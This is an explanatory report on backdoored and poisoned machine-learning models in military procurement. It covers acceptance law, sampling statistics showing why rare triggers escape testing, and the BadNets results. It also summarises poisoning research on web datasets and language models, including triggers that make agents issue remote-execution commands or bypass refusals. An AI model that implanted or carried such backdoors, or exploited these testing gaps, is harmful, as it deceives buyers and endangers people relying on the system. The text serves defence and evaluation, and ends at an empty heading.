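# Backdoored and poisoned military AI models that pass acceptance testing

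## Backdoors, poisoning and the acceptance of military models

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is implanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model works as its buyer expects on every other input. US government documents usually call a backdoor a trojan. Backdoors matter to armed forces because many of the models they might buy are built on data and earlier models that came from somebody else, and because a backdoored model can do well on the performance test that strongly influences the decision to take delivery.

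There is no public record of an adversary using a backdoored model against a military. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe most publicly disclosed cases as academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. Experiments with the programme's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Reese and colleagues warn against treating this as a guarantee of safety, which seems right because a backdoor that works as intended leaves very little evidence.

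### How a classifier learns a rule

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "truck" or "tank". To train one, developers collect examples and label each with its correct class. An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. Through a series of layers, the network combines these numbers with its own numbers, called weights, by multiplication and addition. This produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. At first the answers are poor. A formula called the loss function measures the gap between the scores and the correct label as a single number, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly, across all the examples, to reduce that number. The developers then test the finished model on images they held back from training.

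The rule a neural network follows is whatever its trained weights compute, and no one writes it down. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce the loss on the training examples. If the cows in those examples always stand on grass, the network can do well by responding to the grass. Reese and colleagues mention this shortcut as typical of what models learn without an attacker.

A backdoor exploits the same weakness. Suppose that some of the training images contain an odd mark and all carry the same label, whatever they depict. A network that links the mark to the label reduces its loss on those images. Since the mark occurs almost nowhere else, this extra rule barely affects the loss on other images, and a network with millions of weights can learn it alongside the normal classification. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute,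 the classifier learns to associate such a mark, called a trigger, with the attacker's chosen class, and then puts any image that contains the trigger into that class. An attacker who can alter the weights directly can achieve the same result without poisoning the training data.

A reviewer can read source code line by line for a suspicious instruction but cannot check a model's weights this way, because no single weight corresponds to a statement such as "ignore anyone with this mark". The largest models that the intelligence programme's test team built had up to 9 billion weights.

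### The soldier with the patch

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, gives a simple military example in *TrojAI*, its public description of the same programme. A model sorts people into possible soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An adversary implants a backdoor that makes the model classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

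According to IARPA, a useful trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment, because a common one would degrade the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious. Ideally the adversary also controls the trigger, but it can be something that already exists in the world if it appears only when the adversary wants the model to fail. A patch that one unit sews on before an operation meets these conditions, but a patch worn by half the army would not, because users would soon notice the errors.

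Two measurements describe a backdoored model. *Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. If it is right about 970 of 1,000 people who wear no patch, its clean accuracy is 97%. The *attack success rate*, written *a*, is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If it labels 95 of 100 patch-wearing soldiers as civilians, *a* is 0.95. (The figures are invented for illustration.) The attack success rate should exclude civilians wearing the patch, because the label the attacker wants is also the correct one for them.

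Clean accuracy puts no limit on *a*. A model with a clean accuracy of 97% can have an *a* near zero or near one. The buyer can measure clean accuracy with ordinary images, but measuring *a* directly requires images that contain the trigger, and the person who chose the trigger has no reason to disclose it.

### Faults that resemble a backdoor

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. It is a common way to implant a backdoor, but it also includes cruder sabotage. NIST calls attacks that degrade a model's overall performance *availability poisoning*. In an early case, researchers trained a spam filter on messages labelled as spam but full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Such attacks usually show up in standard accuracy figures because the drop is large. A good test result therefore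 gives some reassurance about availability poisoning, but none about backdoors or what NIST calls *targeted poisoning*, in which the attacker changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs without needing a trigger.

To create an adversarial example, an attacker searches for a change to the input that makes an honestly trained model fail, without tampering with the model itself. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study of Air Force testing, gives as the standard case a slightly altered stop sign that a system classified as a speed limit sign. The documentation for TrojAI uses almost the same example for a backdoor, in which a model trained to respond to a post-it note reports a speed limit when the note is on a stop sign. According to NIST, an attacker needs control over only the input for an adversarial example, but needs influence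 over both the training and the later input for a backdoor.

That difference lies in the model's history, which a tester who has only the model may be unable to recover. Reese and colleagues found that when a patch on an image produced a strong misclassification, it could be a trojan or an adversarial example, and when a model kept getting one category wrong, the cause could simply be bad training. Their test team tried to distinguish these cases by building models that were accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem. A reproducible failure of this kind is reason enough to withhold acceptance, whatever its cause, but it is much weaker evidence of sabotage.

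Malicious code in a model file is a separate problem from a backdoor in the model's weights. Some file formats allow a model to carry instructions that run when a user loads it and can attack the computer. Reese and colleagues cite the discovery of such models in a public repository, and note that they relied on no hidden trigger. The natural defence is ordinary software security, such as malware scanning and file formats that cannot hold executable code. This does little against a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers, so a clean malware scan is no evidence of what the model will do when a patch appears in its input.

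### A vehicle classifier and the people who handle it

In a hypothetical purchase, a programme office wants software that identifies vehicles in drone video and separates military from civilian ones. The prime contractor downloads a public base model, an image network that another organisation trained and published, and adapts it using labelled vehicle images bought from a data vendor. Government testers then draw 3,000 images at random from a stated population of drone footage and compare the model's answers with the correct ones. The contract sets the number of errors the government will tolerate.

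IARPA notes that developers create many AI models by modifying one that somebody published online, and that a trojan could survive the modification. Several parties each know only part of such a model's history.

| Party | Part in the purchase | What it can know |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Writes the technical requirements and the tests | What the contract obliges the contractor to hand over |
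| Contracting officer | Accepts or rejects the model for the government | What the programme office and testers report |
| Prime contractor | Adapts the base model and delivers the product | Its own training run, but little of what happened before it |
| Data vendor | Sells the labelled images | Who collected and labelled them, if it kept records |
| Base-model publisher | Releases the weights to anyone who wants them | How it trained the original network |
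| Government testers | Run the 3,000-image test and any field trials | The model's answers on the inputs they chose |

The rules for this division of labour are in Part 46 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most US government purchasing, which the FAR Council has rewritten in its *FAR Overhaul*. The office responsible for the technical requirements prescribes the inspections and tests, and the contracting office writes them into the contract. If the programme office asks only for an accuracy test, the contracting officer has no obvious reason to add others.

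The government can inspect subcontractors when its interest requires it, and doing so does not relieve the prime contractor of its responsibilities. These provisions cover the data vendor if it is a subcontractor. They probably do not cover the publisher of the base model, which only put a file on the internet and may not know that the contractor exists. The prime contractor is therefore responsible for a component whose origins it may be unable to explain.

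US defence programmes distinguish developmental testing, which checks a system against its requirements, from operational testing, which tries it under realistic conditions. According to a National Academies committee, developmental tests on held-out data can expose attacks that push performance below the required level, and operational tests can expose the effects of a harsh environment. The committee judged that testing for backdoors against all possible triggers is intractable. It looked instead to measures that make the attack hard to carry out and to monitoring the model in use.

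The National Academies quote a 2023 Defence Department directive on autonomous weapons. Under it, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's senior official for such trials, evaluates the weapons under his oversight in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". Triggering a backdoor in the field is plainly adversary action. If the vehicle classifier were part of a weapon that the directive covers, testers would have to evaluate it against such triggers, which no available test could fully do.

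### What acceptance settles

Under Part 46, acceptance is the act by which an authorised representative of the government takes ownership of supplies, or approves services, as performance of the contract. It acknowledges that what the contractor delivered meets the contract's requirements for quality and quantity. The responsibility belongs to the contracting officer, who can assign it to a contract administration office or another agency, and a decision by that office binds the government. Title to supplies passes at formal acceptance unless the contract provides for an earlier transfer. (Whether the government may open up, retrain or share the model is a separate question of data rights.)

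The contracting officer should ordinarily reject supplies that do not conform to the contract, but must usually give the contractor a chance to correct them first. The officer can also accept them conditionally, setting a date for the missing work and withholding money until it is delivered. That might suit a model that passes its accuracy test but comes without the training records the contract required. If the government does not send a notice of rejection promptly, it may in some cases be legally deemed to have accepted the supplies. A programme that wants another month to examine a model should therefore write that month into the contract.

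Under the standard inspection clause for fixed-price supplies, acceptance is conclusive, which rules out most later complaints. The exceptions are latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud, and any others the contract provides. If an exception applies, the government can require the contractor to correct or replace the item at no increase in price. The FAR's earlier text defines a latent defect as one that exists at acceptance and that a reasonable inspection cannot discover.

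The government may find it hard to claim that a backdoor is a latent defect. If the contract asked only for a certain accuracy on random images, the contractor can reply that the model had that accuracy and still has it. The government would then need to find another requirement that the model breached. Alleging fraud is a poor substitute when a data vendor deceived the contractor. The contractor can also dispute what a reasonable inspection would have included, and as tools for examining models become more common, it can more easily argue that a buyer who ran none of them did not inspect reasonably. How a court would rule on either point is uncertain, so a buyer would do better to settle both in the contract.

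Part 46 gives the buyer some basis for doing so. It defines complex items as those whose quality characteristics are "not wholly visible in the end item", so that conformity must be established progressively, through measurements, tests and controls during purchasing and manufacture as well as on the finished product. This description fits a trained network well, though the drafters presumably had machinery in mind. For complex or critical items, the government can impose higher-level quality requirements, which can cover control of the work and its documentation. A warranty can give the government the right to have defects corrected for a stated period after acceptance. Warranties are optional, and a contracting officer deciding whether to use one must consider, among other factors, how hard it is to detect defects before acceptance.

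When the government buys a commercial product, however, it must rely on the contractor's existing quality assurance instead of inspecting and testing the product itself before the contractor tenders it, unless inspection during production is customary in that market. How much of the vehicle classifier's development the government sees may therefore depend on whether the classifier counts as a commercial product.

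These provisions are still changing. In June, the White House budget office (OMB, 2026) announced the first of three releases of proposed rules to put the FAR overhaul through formal rulemaking. Agencies had already adopted the rewritten parts through interim deviations, so some current contracts use the old wording and others use the new. The terms that apply to a particular model are those in its contract.

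In practice, acceptance also shifts the burden of finding faults to the government. Before acceptance, the contractor has to deliver something that meets the requirements, and the government can decline to pay if it doesn't. Afterwards, the government has to notice the fault, trace it to the model and show that it was there on the day of acceptance. With the vehicle classifier, the first sign of a backdoor might be a single armoured vehicle labelled as a civilian truck, a mistake that an accurate model without a backdoor also makes now and then.

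## What a random-sample test shows and why a trigger escapes it

The 3,000-image trial of the vehicle classifier is a random-sample acceptance test. The government draws *n* inputs at random from a stated population and accepts or rejects the model based on its errors. A good result supports a definite claim about how often the model will fail on similar inputs, but it provides almost no evidence about a rare trigger.

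### What 3,000 correct answers support

Suppose the model gets all 3,000 images right. Its failure rate *p*, the chance that it gets a randomly drawn image wrong, is still unknown. It gets one image right with probability 1 − *p*, so if the images are independent, it gets all *n* right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a failure rate of 1%, a perfect score over 3,000 images would happen less than once in a trillion tests. With a failure rate of 0.01%, it would happen in about 74% of them. The tester looks for the rate in between at which a perfect score has a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

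*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 3,000 images this is 0.0998%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had a more than 95% chance of making at least one error, so 0.0998% is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The formula is very close to 3/*n*, so 300 correct answers support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%.

Engineers have long certified mechanical and electrical equipment this way, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies the method to models that sort inputs into two classes. But most classifiers make some errors. If the vehicle classifier gets 90 of the 3,000 images wrong, its measured error rate is 3%, and the tester needs a range for the true rate. For large samples and low failure rates, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the measured rate plus or minus *z* times the square root of the measured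 rate divided by *n*, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the range is about 2.4% to 3.6%.

Proving that a model meets a strict requirement takes more images if the test allows for some failures. If the contract sets a failure rate below 0.1% and the true rate is half that, the same formula gives a minimum of 7,700 images. Labelling that many is a lot of work, but a programme office could pay for it.

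### Where the images come from

These limits hold only for the population the testers sampled. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) explicitly assumes that the test set statistically represents the operational profile, the pattern of inputs the model will receive in use. If all the test footage comes from a desert range in summer, 3,000 correct answers support a claim only about desert ranges in summer.

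The images must also be independent, and consecutive frames of drone video usually aren't. They show the same vehicle from almost the same angle, so a model that gets one right will probably get the next right too. If the 3,000 images come from only 60 flights and the model's success depends mostly on the flight, the test gives little more information than 60 independent trials. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 5%, fifty times the claimed figure.

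A third assumption is that nobody chooses the inputs to make the model fail. The 0.1% limit is an average over the population and puts no limit on any particular group within it. If a group makes up one image in 2,000 and the model fails on every image in that group but no others, its failure rate is 0.05%. If inputs arrive by chance, the group is rare and the harm is small. But an opponent who knows what defines the group can make every vehicle it sends part of that group.

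A Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing (2025) recognises this gap between average and worst-case performance and advises testers to measure the two separately, probably with different methods. Conventional experimental design may work for the average. For the worst case, the guidebook recommends red-teaming, in which testers look for failures as an adversary would and use each result to choose the next input. The guidebook warns that conventional designs tend to overestimate how predictable a machine-learning system is, because they assume that its response changes smoothly between tested points. A backdoor is an extreme exception to that assumption, since a small patch can change the answer completely.

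### The chance of drawing the trigger

The trigger frequency, *r*, is the share of inputs in the test population that happen to carry the trigger. A randomly drawn image produces a triggered failure if it carries the trigger and the backdoor works on it, which has probability *r* times *a*, the attack success rate. The chance that *n* images include no such failure is (1 − *ra*)^*n*, so the chance that the test exposes the backdoor at least once is

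1 − (1 − *ra*)^*n*.

Suppose one image in a million carries the trigger and *a* is 0.95. Over 3,000 images, the chance of at least one triggered failure is about 0.3%. To raise that chance to 95%, the testers would need about 3.2 million images, of which only about three would carry the trigger. At ten seconds per image, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to label them all.

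| Trigger frequency *r* | Chance of a triggered failure in 3,000 images | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | 310 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 3,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 32,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.8% | 320,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 3.2 million |

(*a* is 0.95 in every row.) The test works well against triggers that appear in at least one image in a thousand, but quickly becomes ineffective for rarer ones. An adversary can do the same calculation, and the TrojAI documentation notes that a common trigger would activate the backdoor on test data. If the trigger is a mark that nobody has yet painted on a vehicle, *r* is zero and no existing footage will contain it.

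Even if the sample includes a triggered image, somebody has to recognise the failure. The vehicle classifier makes about 90 ordinary errors in 3,000 images, and chance would move that total by about nine from one test to another, so a single triggered failure that raises it to 91 would not stand out. A reviewer who looks through the errors will find vehicles that are blurred, in shadow or under trees, and one tank with an odd mark on its side. That image alone does not show that the mark caused the error. The reviewer could find out by putting the mark on other images and running the model again, but would first need some reason to suspect the mark.

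Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of a pass. Suppose that before the test an official puts the chance of a one-in-a-million backdoor at 1%. A clean model is certain to get through without a triggered failure, and a backdoored one gets through with a probability of 0.99715. The revised chance of a backdoor is

(0.01 × 0.99715) / (0.01 × 0.99715 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.00997,

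or about 0.997%. The official should be almost exactly as suspicious as before. Even this tiny reduction assumes that the reviewers would have recognised a triggered failure. With a trigger that appears in one image in a thousand, the same pass would cut the 1% suspicion to about 0.06%, so a random-sample test is useful evidence against a careless attacker.

### BadNets and later measurements

The calculation assumes that a model can be accurate on ordinary images and still have an attack success rate near one. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated this, and Reese and colleagues describe it as the first work on backdoors in image classifiers. Its scenario closely resembles an acceptance test. A user pays an outside party to train a network, holds back images the trainer never sees, and accepts the network only if it reaches a target accuracy on them. The malicious trainer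 has to meet that target while implanting a backdoor.

Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits. The trigger was a small bright mark in one corner, and they checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary image, so no image in the test set contained the trigger. In one version of the attack, the backdoored network got 0.48% of ordinary digits wrong, against 0.50% for an honestly trained network, and gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99% of triggered digits. The researchers concluded that validation testing alone could not detect the attack.

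In a more realistic experiment, the researchers used a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The attacker wanted stop signs with a certain sticker, about the size of a Post-it note, to be classified as speed-limit signs. The researchers trained a separate network for each of three stickers.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
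|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | Not reported |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A buyer who required 87% accuracy would have accepted all four networks, and a buyer who chose the most accurate would have picked the one with the flower backdoor. In another version, where the attacker wanted wrong answers of any kind, the network was 86.4% accurate on ordinary signs and 1.3% accurate on signs with a yellow square. The network without a backdoor was still 82.0% accurate on signs with the same square, so the square alone explains only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

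One possible warning does not show up in the averages. The network with the bomb backdoor classified 76.3% of ordinary speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the honest network. A buyer who asked for results by class might have noticed the weakness, but without an honest network for comparison, speed-limit signs would have looked like a class that was hard to classify.

Gu and colleagues also retrained a backdoored US network on clean images of Swedish signs, much as the prime contractor adapts its public base model. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs, against 72.7% for a network adapted from one without a backdoor, so the compromised model would have scored higher on an ordinary accuracy test. Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. When the trigger was present, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 61.6%, against 70.2% for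 the other network.

The evidence from physical tests was thin. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph cannot show how often a physical trigger works at different distances, in different weather or from a moving aircraft. The networks were also weak by present standards.

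Later work has found the same gap in other kinds of model. *6DAttack* (2025) tested networks that estimate an object's position and orientation from an image. Without the trigger, the backdoored networks were about as accurate as unattacked ones, and with it the attack reached a success rate of 100%. The attacker's control was less precise when the underlying model performed poorly. If that holds more widely, a buyer who demands higher accuracy on trigger-free inputs gains no protection from backdoors and may make the attack more reliable.

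*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that diagnoses faults in physical systems under computer control. Its F1-score, a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms, was high on clean data and low on triggered data for every class of fault. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, report consistently high attack success with a negligible loss of clean accuracy on two widely used types of image network. (Theoretical work on cryptography suggests that for some backdoors, more thorough testing would not help either.)

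All these researchers added the trigger themselves, so they knew what it was. Their figures show what is possible in experiments and don't measure how many delivered models contain a backdoor.

### Error rates once the adversary acts

In the field, the trigger frequency of the test population no longer matters, because the adversary decides where to put the trigger. Trigger use, *q*, is the share of field inputs on which it does so. If *e* is the model's ordinary error rate, the overall error rate is approximately

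(1 − *q*)*e* + *qa*.

The first term covers the inputs without the trigger and the second covers those with it. If *e* is 0.03, *a* is 0.95 and the adversary puts the trigger on half of the inputs, the error rate is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 49%. The government's test correctly measured the 3% error rate on inputs without the trigger, but the adversary can change the inputs on any day it chooses. If *q* is zero for two years and rises sharply on the night of an attack, operators will have seen accurate service until then and had no warning.

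The overall error rate can also make the damage look small. Suppose that 2% of the images show enemy armoured vehicles and that every one of those vehicles carries the trigger. The formula then gives an error rate of about 4.8%, up from 3%, even though the classifier misses 95% of the vehicles it was bought to find. A busy unit might blame the increase on bad weather. A programme that monitors a fielded model should therefore count errors separately for the classes that matter most.

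Copies of a backdoored classifier can fail together because they all have the same weights and therefore the same backdoor. Given the same image, every copy normally gives the same answer. Many reliability calculations, however, treat failures as independent. If two sensors each miss a target 3% of the time for unrelated reasons, both miss it only 0.09% of the time. This reasoning suits parts that wear out at different moments. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, software does not wear out, and the discovery of its defects does not follow traditional failure-rate models.

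Suppose that three drones carrying the classifier view a vehicle from different angles and report the majority verdict. If their ordinary errors are independent, a 3% error rate for each drone becomes about 0.26% for the group. If an adversary adds a trigger that works from each angle with a probability of 0.95, at least two of the three drones will give the wrong answer about 99.3% of the time, so voting makes the attack more reliable than it was against a single drone.

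An adversary can defeat every unit that uses a backdoored model within the same hour by displaying the trigger to all of them. A mechanical fault, by contrast, might ground a few aircraft in a week, and commanders can plan spares around that rate. Using models from different suppliers makes failures somewhat more independent, provided that the suppliers did not adapt the same base model or train on the same poisoned data.

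### When sampling does help

Random sampling remains a good defence against triggers that are common in everyday scenes. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors triggered by ordinary features, such as a red car or a person wearing glasses. If such a feature appears in one image in a hundred, a 3,000-image test will contain about 30 examples, and the model will get nearly all of them wrong. Testers could still miss the pattern, because with an ordinary error rate of 3%, the total would rise only from about 90 errors to about 118, which might be within the contract's limit. They are much more likely to find it if they sort the errors by visible features, such as colour, markings and background, than if they look only at the total.

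The same sorting can reveal natural trojans, Reese and colleagues' term for trigger-like weaknesses that a model learns by itself from flawed data. If a model has learned to identify cows by the grass around them, for example, the shortcut will show up once the test includes enough cows on sand or concrete.

Testers can improve their chances of finding a trigger with a stratified sample. They divide the population into groups, called strata, by features such as terrain, season or vehicle type, and draw a fixed number of images from each. Suppose a trigger appears on one vehicle in 100 at a particular base, and images from that base make up one in 10,000 of the population. The trigger then appears in one image in a million, so an ordinary random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it. A stratified sample with 300 images from that base has a 95% chance.

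Stratified sampling helps only if the testers choose the right strata, and the adversary will not tell them which those are. It also leaves fewer images in each stratum. With ten strata of 300 images each, even a model that makes no errors can be shown only to have an error rate below about 1% in each stratum. The testers must also weight the results by the real size of each stratum before they quote an overall error rate. These drawbacks usually seem acceptable for a military classifier, because a commander needs to know whether the model works on a particular type of vehicle in a particular place, which a single average cannot show.

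Test sites that resemble the theatre help for a similar reason. Local road signs, vehicle markings and camouflage may be almost absent from footage shot in the United States but common where the model will operate. If one of them is a trigger, testing on footage from the theatre raises *r* from nearly zero to a level where a few thousand images might be enough to reveal it. Realistic sites also expose ordinary weaknesses, which are probably more common than sabotage, but they cannot expose a trigger that the adversary holds back until it needs it.

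### Test data that hides the fault

The calculations so far assume that the test labels are correct. That assumption may fail if the vendor that supplied the training images also supplies the test images. Suppose the vendor's data contains tanks with a certain mark, labelled as civilian vehicles. The classifier learns from the training set to associate the mark with civilian vehicles. When a marked tank appears in the test set, the model classifies it as civilian, which matches the false label, so the test records a correct answer.

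When a buyer's test labels come from the poisoned source, a larger sample doesn't help, because every additional triggered image adds another apparent success. An honestly trained classifier would identify the tank correctly and be marked wrong, so the contaminated test favours the compromised model. In the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues deliberately scored triggered images against the attacker's labels, so a low error rate meant that the attack had worked. The buyer unknowingly scores triggered images the same way.

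Even if the labels are correct, a supplier that selects the test images can leave out those that carry the trigger, or those on which the model does badly for reasons unrelated to tampering. The National Academies warn that if an adversary manipulates the test data, testers may never properly examine some important operational scenarios. They call for isolating the model, the test data and the testing tools during development.

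An honest supplier can also spoil a test if it knows the images in advance. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* considers developers who have already adjusted their systems with the aim of passing. Developers normally adjust a model on one set of images and test it on fresh ones. If they adjust it on the images that the government will use, those images are no longer a random sample of unfamiliar inputs, and the 3/*n* limit no longer applies.

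The operational testing rules in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) address part of this problem. They distinguish ordinary test datasets from independent ones. Ordinary test data may come from the same population as the training data, and developers and testers share it so that they evaluate the model consistently. Independent test data must have no images or other instances in common with the training, validation or ordinary test sets, and testers must not share it with developers. It should represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike those in the training data. Under the manual, testing may also include expanding the independent set over time to make it more comprehensive.

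An official who reads a test report should therefore find out which kind of dataset produced the headline figure. A score on shared data helps track development but is weak evidence for accepting the model. Even a set with no shared images can contain the same false labels if it comes from the same vendor, so the official also needs to know who collected the images and who labelled them.

The government can check the labels with the same arithmetic it uses to check the model. If 1% of the labels in a test set are false, a random sample of 300 images has about a 95% chance of including at least one false label. Government staff who know the vehicles can relabel those 300 images without seeing the vendor's answers, then investigate every disagreement. If only one label in a thousand is false, they need about 3,000 images, which is the entire test set in the vehicle purchase.

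## Where in the supply chain a trigger can be implanted

Besides a data vendor who supplies false labels, many other people can implant a backdoor in the vehicle classifier between the first photograph and deployment. They can change the training data, the weights, the network's structure or the computer that runs the classifier.

| Entry point | Who has access | What they could change | Trace it leaves |
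|---|---|---|---|
| Collected or scraped data | Anyone who can post on, edit or buy a website the dataset draws on | The images or text the model learns from | Altered items, if the developer kept its copy of the data |
| Labelling | Staff of the labelling firm | The labels | Wrong labels, which lead to a person only if the firm recorded who assigned them |
| Base model | Its publisher, or someone who uploads an altered copy | Anything in the model | For a copy, a difference from the original file; for a dishonest publisher, perhaps only the weights themselves |
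| Fine-tuning | The contractor's engineers and data suppliers | Training examples, code and settings | Poisoned examples, code changes and logs, if the contractor kept them |
| Direct change of weights | Anyone who can overwrite the model file | The weights | A difference from an earlier copy, but no poisoned data |
| Architecture | Whoever designs the network or edits its definition | The operations the network performs | Extra operations that a reviewer could find |
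| Conversion and compression | Makers and users of the conversion tools | The version that runs on field hardware | A difference from a fresh conversion with trusted tools |
| Storage and updates | Administrators of file stores and update servers | The whole model | A difference from the file the government accepted |
| The running machine | Chip suppliers, or an intruder on the server | The weights in memory, or the chip's calculations | Often nothing in the stored file |

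### Data from the web

The vendor's drone footage may come from a single known source, but the base model probably learned from images collected on the web. Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing the images themselves. Each developer has to download the images, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose the images that later developers download from it.

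Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured this weakness in ten datasets. In August 2022, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains for $1,000 to control at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 images in a set of 400 million.

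Earlier experiments had implanted backdoors with about that share of poisoned data, but assumed the attacker controlled both the image and its caption. The buyer of a domain controls only the image, so the $60 figure is the price of access and doesn't prove the attack would work. Carlini and colleagues also showed that datasets built from periodic snapshots of Wikipedia could capture a malicious edit before a moderator reversed it. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

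The researchers notified the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted integrity checks. For these checks, the maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each image, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. Developers can then discard any download that doesn't match its hash. The researchers also supplied a patch that added these checks to the most popular download tool. The 2022 prices therefore no longer apply when a developer uses a protected dataset and runs the check.

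A matching hash shows only that an image is the one the maintainer saw, so the check doesn't protect against images that were already malicious when the maintainer listed them. It also rejects images that a website has resized or saved in another format, which gives developers a reason to leave it off. A programme office should ask whether the base model's developer ran the check, though a contractor that downloaded only the finished weights may not know.

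An attacker may not need to own a website, since anyone can add text to somebody else's page through a public comment section. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much of this text would survive web crawling and subsequent filtering, and concluded that comments are a possible route into the training data of language models. Filtering a dataset by each website's reputation would give limited protection, because the malicious text can be on a reputable site.

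### How much poisoned data is enough

An attacker who can add data still needs to add enough of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much is enough for large language models. These models write text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

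The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

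Before this study, researchers usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The results suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share. This is likely because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to make the network unlearn the rule. A buyer should therefore not be reassured much if a supplier says that only a tiny fraction of its data came from unknown sources.

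Souly and colleagues chose gibberish largely because they could measure it as soon as training finished. An adversary could use this attack to choose when to disable a language model that a headquarters relied on, but the failure would be obvious and users would stop trusting the output at once. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model give plausible but false answers, which would be far more dangerous. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work found it harder to make models write vulnerable code or ignore their safeguards. The main experiments also left out the further training that developers give a language model before release. ExecutiveGov, a trade site for US government contractors, overstated the finding when it reported that 250 documents could backdoor a language model of any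 size.

In one of the study's smaller experiments, which came closer to real harm, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined how well the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data to do this, which posting on the public web does not normally provide.

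Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful action directly. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web data, then used clean data to turn them into agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would let the attacker run software on the user's machine. When 0.1% of the web data was poisoned, the largest model issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts if the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string of characters. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts, so the rates for a single attempt are lower.

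The poisoned share of 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string, in a single training run. The gibberish attack needed 250 documents, so that number is not enough for every kind of behaviour. However, success rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one with the file-path trigger, and many commercial models are much larger than any of the three. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

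Attackers who can reach the fine-tuning data seem to need fewer examples to implant this kind of behaviour. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, *SilentCall* (2026) found no backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. Whether a run near the threshold produced a backdoor depended on chance. The training loss did not reveal the backdoors, so a normal training log is weak evidence that a model is safe.

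All these experiments used language models. They give no threshold for the vehicle classifier, which learns from images and has far fewer possible answers.

### Labellers, engineers and publishers

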